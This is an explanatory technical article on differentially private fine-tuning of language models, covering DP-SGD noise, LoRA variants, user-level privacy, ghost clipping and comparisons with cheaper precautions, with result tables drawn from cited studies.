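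Private training often doesn't work much better with fewer parameters, even though less total noise is added. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found this in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. They trained GPT-2 to describe restaurants from tables of facts, a task called E2E, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many phrases match a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. At an epsilon of 8, training all 125 million parameters scored 63.2, and training a LoRA adapter with about 150,000 parameters scored 63.4, although the noise vector for the full model is 29 times as long at the same z and C. Prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model reads alongside the text, used about 10 million parameters and scored only 49.3, although it nearly matched the other methods without privacy.

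The noise's total length exaggerates its harm because the noise spreads evenly over all directions, with a standard deviation of zC in each, however many parameters there are. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, note that most of a gradient's magnitude lies in a few directions, and that earlier researchers used this to explain why private training works in large models. Noise in the remaining directions does little damage if the loss hardly changes along them.

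The evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) reports that differentially private training reduced accuracy much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Some of the poor results may come from mistakes, since Li and colleagues traced an earlier one to a bug in mixed-precision arithmetic.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz also compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise on judging film reviews. With a clipping length of 10, both runs reached a similar final loss, but the run with noise took longer. Part of the effect of noise is therefore extra training time. They caution that either clipping or noise could explain a gap in final accuracy.

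### Results by task

Two studies from 2021 made private fine-tuning look practical. One of them, *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues), raised average accuracy on four language tasks to 90.3%, from 83.9% for the best earlier private method. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 93.4%.

The table combines their results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 XL with Li and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and the chat model DialoGPT. The GPT-J rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026).

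| Model | Task and measure | Training data | Privacy unit | Epsilon | With privacy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | SST-2: is a film review positive? (accuracy) | Over 60,000 examples | One example | 6.7 | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | Under 400,000 examples | One example | 6.7 | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | QQP: do two questions mean the same? (accuracy) | Under 400,000 examples | One example | 6.7 | 87.4% | 92.2% |
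| GPT-2 | E2E: describe a restaurant (BLEU) | Over 40,000 examples | One example | 8 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | DART: describe a table entry (BLEU) | Over 60,000 examples | One example | 6.8 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| DialoGPT-medium | Persona-Chat: casual conversation (perplexity, lower is better) | About 130,000 examples | One example | 8 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | Write articles on science (correct claims) | 20,355 articles | 512 tokens | 8 | 53.5% | 56.1% |
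| GPT-J 6B | Write articles on recent AI (correct claims) | 20,355 articles | 512 tokens | 8 | 31.6% | 37.7% |

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy only a little when the model has already learned most of what a task requires. RoBERTa learns to recognize praise during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect praise with a label. Li and colleagues made this easier by having the model complete the sentence "It is ..." after each review with "awesome" or "terrible", which resembles its pretraining. At an epsilon of 3, this raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa-Base on SST-2 from 86.1% to 91.9%.

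Larger models also lost less. On MNLI, Yu and colleagues measured a drop of 4.1 points for RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-Large.

New facts are much harder to learn with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J because its pretraining data end in 2020, then trained it with LoRA on later Wikipedia articles. They prompted it with each title, split the resulting article into single claims, and had another model check the claims against the original article. On AI products that didn't exist in 2020, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before training. The private model also invented claims where it had failed to learn the facts.

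Perplexity, the usual measure in this field, can fail to reveal factual errors. On many of the science topics, the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims. Private training might therefore be good enough for a clinic that wants a model to write in its house style, but probably not for one that wants the model to know a new treatment protocol. The privacy guarantee in this test was also weaker than it looks, because an article that filled five sequences of 512 tokens would have an epsilon of 40 as a whole.

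Once a model has a privacy guarantee, strengthening it often reduces accuracy only a little further. DialoGPT's perplexity rose from 14.3 without privacy to 16.8 at an epsilon of 8 and 17.6 at 3. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), GPT-2's perplexity on clinical notes was 26.6 at an epsilon of 6.37 and 33.1 at 0.22, although e^ε fell from 584 to 1.2. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 7.7, but this was measured on its own training notes, which the model had partly memorised. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) shows the same pattern for LoRA on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 28.9 without privacy and between 53.8 and 60.4 at the four privacy levels tested. A customer who has accepted the initial loss should therefore try a stricter epsilon before settling for 8.

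Other recent tests mostly use small models. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* reports lower accuracy on medical questions after private training of Qwen-3-0.6B. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia 1B improved on its new task with no noticeable loss on other text. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, however, concludes that plain LoRA preserves general language ability better than private training does.

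In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) use privately generated text to choose which layers to train. This raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M on four tasks from 65.0% to 67.3% at an epsilon of 5, but they still describe the gap to ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for private fine-tuning of the largest open-weight models that hosting services now offer, so it is unclear whether the advantage of larger models continues at that scale.

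### Batch size and dataset size

DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and then divides by the batch size. With the noise multiplier z and the clipping norm C both set to 1, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, for a batch of 64 examples and 0.00024 for a batch of 4,096. Over the adapter's 40 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 99 for the smaller batch and 1.5 for the larger one. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1 in both cases.

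The larger batch needs 64 times as much computation per step. If the dataset stays the same size, each example is also used 64 times as often, which raises epsilon unless the trainer adds more noise. Li and colleagues found that larger batches still work better for a fixed number of steps, because the noise they require grows more slowly than the batch. When they instead fixed the number of passes over the data, large batches worked best with a high learning rate. The small batches and low learning rates common in ordinary fine-tuning did considerably worse.

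A larger dataset reduces the noise without weakening the guarantee. In the simplest case, every step uses all N records. The formula for bell-curve noise then gives a z of 10 for 100 steps with an epsilon of 5.3, whatever N is. If C is 1, the noise in any one direction of the average has a standard deviation of 10/N per step and √100 × 10/N = 100/N over the whole run.

Suppose that m records contain some pattern, and that each pushes the model towards it with a twentieth of its clipped gradient. Over 100 steps, the total push is 100 × m/(20N), which is m/20 times the noise. This ratio depends on how many records share the pattern, and taking fewer steps doesn't improve it, because the push and the noise shrink together.

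| Records | Length of noise per step, 40 million parameters | Push ÷ noise, pattern in every record | Push ÷ noise, pattern in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 211 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 500 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 5,000 | 50 |

The twentieth is only an illustration of what a customer with a few hundred records can expect. The model might learn something that nearly every record shares, such as the layout of a letter, but an instruction in the prompt could often teach that without using private data. The noise hides anything found in only three records. Noise in all the other directions also forces the customer to use a very low learning rate. Every experiment in the main table had at least 20,000 records, so their small losses are weak evidence of what a customer of this size would see.

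Consistent with this, Ramesh and colleagues found that private models learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and that under stricter privacy guarantees they failed to learn even facts that recurred much more often.

### Noise in both LoRA matrices

LoRA has a difficulty of its own, because the model multiplies two noisy matrices. If ξ_B and ξ_A are the noise in B and A, then

(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + B ξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A

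If B and A are single numbers, 0.5 and 2, adding noise of 0.3 to each changes their product from 1 to 0.8 × 2.3 = 1.84. The last term, the product of the two noise values, contributes 0.09 of the 0.84 error. Doubling the noise would double the two middle terms but quadruple the last one, to 0.36.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, introduced FFA-LoRA, which freezes A, to avoid this problem. In the example, the result would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The method also halves the number of trained parameters and removes the mismatch from averaging B and A separately. The researchers tested it on RoBERTa-Large with three clients that had very different mixes of labels and each added their own noise:

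| Task | LoRA, no privacy | FFA-LoRA, no privacy | LoRA, ε = 6 | FFA-LoRA, ε = 6 | LoRA, ε = 1 | FFA-LoRA, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.0% | 85.1% | 39.5% | 78.8% | 33.8% | 75.1% |
| SST-2 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| QQP | 83.5% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| QNLI | 89.0% | 90.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so LoRA with privacy did little better than guessing. The multiplied noise probably doesn't fully explain this. Sun and colleagues simulated a single update in which LoRA had about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning, but they left out the learning rate and the division by the batch size. At the largest settings in their LoRA experiments, one step would add noise of about 0.005 to each entry. The ξ_B ξ_A term would then be about 70 times smaller than the noise from full fine-tuning,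 although it could build up over the 10,000 steps of a run.

LoRA was unstable on MNLI even without privacy, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs. On QNLI at an epsilon of 1, LoRA's accuracy fell from 81.5% at rank 8 to 58.3% at rank 4, even though the multiplied noise should shrink with the rank. The collapse on MNLI therefore seems to come from both the noise and the averaging mismatch. A customer who trains alone has no mismatch. In the E2E test, where one party held all the data, ordinary LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* found LoRA more accurate than FFA-LoRA when the noise protected only the final model and not each client's update.

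Freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn. If A is (1, 0), the adapter responds only to the first number in each input, whatever the value of B. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proves for a simplified model that the remaining loss grows with the angle between the frozen A and the best A. Its method, RoLoRA, avoids this limit by training B and A in turn. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proposes LA-LoRA, which alternates between them within each client's local training and so reintroduces the averaging mismatch.

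### Protecting everything one person contributed

When the privacy unit is a person, N in the dataset calculation becomes the number of people. For a clinic with 10,000 letters from 500 patients, N is 500 instead of 10,000, which makes the noise in the average 20 times as large.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to provide this protection. In example-level sampling, the trainer caps the number of examples per person, runs ordinary DP-SGD, and adds enough noise to hide all of one person's examples. In user-level sampling, the trainer draws people at random, averages each person's gradients, and clips the average.

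Under the first method, raising the cap requires more noise for everybody, while lowering it discards more data. Earlier bounds on epsilon grew exponentially with the cap. Charles and colleagues proved a tighter bound that grows almost linearly, which makes the method usable. The best cap was close to the median number of examples per person, about 128 for posts from the website Stack Overflow. A cap of 128 would exclude 872 posts from someone with 1,000.

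The researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users and on news articles from 8,759 websites, counting each website as a user. For the same amount of computation, user-level sampling did at least as well in every setting on Stack Overflow and better in many settings on the news data. The paper reports the largest advantage when computation is plentiful or when epsilon is small, which means stricter privacy. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) agrees about computation but lists strict privacy among the exceptions where user-level sampling did worse on the news data, so it remains unclear whether strict privacy favors user-level sampling.

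Both methods beat the model without fine-tuning, but two shortcuts make this result look better than it is. For the news data, the main privacy calculation assumed ten times as many websites as there were. The calculation also requires each batch to be drawn at random, but the training shuffled the data instead. Charles and colleagues warn against quoting guarantees calculated this way for real private data. A customer with a few thousand users can't count on the same benefit.

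User-level sampling also takes more programming. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that none of the well-known libraries for private training offered it ready-made.

### Memory and time

Ordinary training only needs the sum of the gradients in a batch, but clipping needs the length of each example's gradient. A simple program stores every example's gradient separately. At four bytes per number, each one takes 32 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 MB for an adapter with 40 million.

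Li and colleagues' "ghost clipping" computes the length without building the gradient. For one linear layer, the squared length is

‖G‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (x_s · x_t)(δ_s · δ_t)

where s and t run over the example's tokens, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take the earlier inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with error signals (0.5, −1) and (1, 1), now as two tokens of one example. The formula gives 5 × 1.25 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = 9.25. Squaring and adding the entries of the full gradient, whose rows are (1, 1, 1.5) and (−2, 1, 0), gives the same number.

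For a 512-token example and a 4096-by-4096 matrix, the program needs two tables of 262,144 numbers each instead of a gradient of 16.8 million numbers. It then runs a second backward pass through the model, with each example's loss scaled down by its clipping factor. In Li and colleagues' tests, this method used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a standard library for private training, and almost as little as ordinary training.

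LoRA makes the trick less necessary. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix has only 131,072 parameters, so storing its gradient for each example takes less space than storing the two tables. *PrivMedChat* (2026) lists lower memory use and less computation for per-example gradients among LoRA's advantages for private training.

The running time of private training depends heavily on the software. Yu and colleagues cite older reports of it taking up to 100 times as long as non-private training, and the private LoRA runs by Ran and colleagues took 7 to 31 times as long. Ghost clipping adds one backward pass per batch.

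With efficient software, large batches can add more compute than clipping does. A thousand steps process 64,000 examples with batches of 64 and 4.1 million with batches of 4,096. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) explains that ordinary training can roughly replace one large batch with several small steps, but private training can't. The customer also has to find suitable settings, and each trial run on the private data weakens the privacy guarantee. Tuning on public data first avoids this.

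Better tools are becoming available. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, an open-source Google library, with a complete workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models. Customers of closed-weight services have fewer options. Marek and colleagues note that the APIs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't offer differentially private fine-tuning.

### Cheaper measures

Ordinary precautions take much less compute than clipping and noise, reduce accuracy much less, and sometimes work well. In Ran and colleagues' tests on news items, heavy dropout gave much of the protection of differential privacy with little loss of quality. Making fewer passes over the data and removing duplicates also help, although a deduplication program would miss a phone number that appears in ten otherwise different letters.

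LoRA alone is a less reliable precaution. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* argues that it protects sensitive data without extra computation. Marek and colleagues tested LoRA against a stronger attacker, who trains a comparison model on other data from the same source. Without noise, the attacker's AUC was 0.86 on chat dialogues and 1.00 on German Wikipedia text. With noise at an epsilon of 8, it fell to 0.69 and 0.59.

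The exact scores may be unreliable. At an epsilon of 0.1, even the best possible attack should reach an AUC of only about 0.525, but several of the study's results are well above that, including 0.66 for LoRA on the German text. The test may have picked up chance differences between members and non-members, but that would not explain the much larger drop when noise was added to LoRA training.

Private synthetic data is the only alternative here with a formal privacy guarantee. The customer trains a text generator with DP-SGD and has it write new records. The customer can then fine-tune any number of models on those records without clipping or noise, because the later training never uses the private data. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-2 models were trained to write Yelp reviews. A classifier trained on reviews from a GPT-2 Large trained with DP-SGD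 was almost as accurate as one trained on reviews from a GPT-2 Large trained without it. Without DP-SGD, the generator reproduced planted secrets 80% of the time.

Sorting reviews is an easy case for synthetic data because a synthetic review can be useful without being true. The generator also has to learn from the private records under the same noise, so this approach doesn't help a customer with only 300 records. If the generator gets facts wrong as often as the private GPT-J models did, every model trained on its output may learn those errors.
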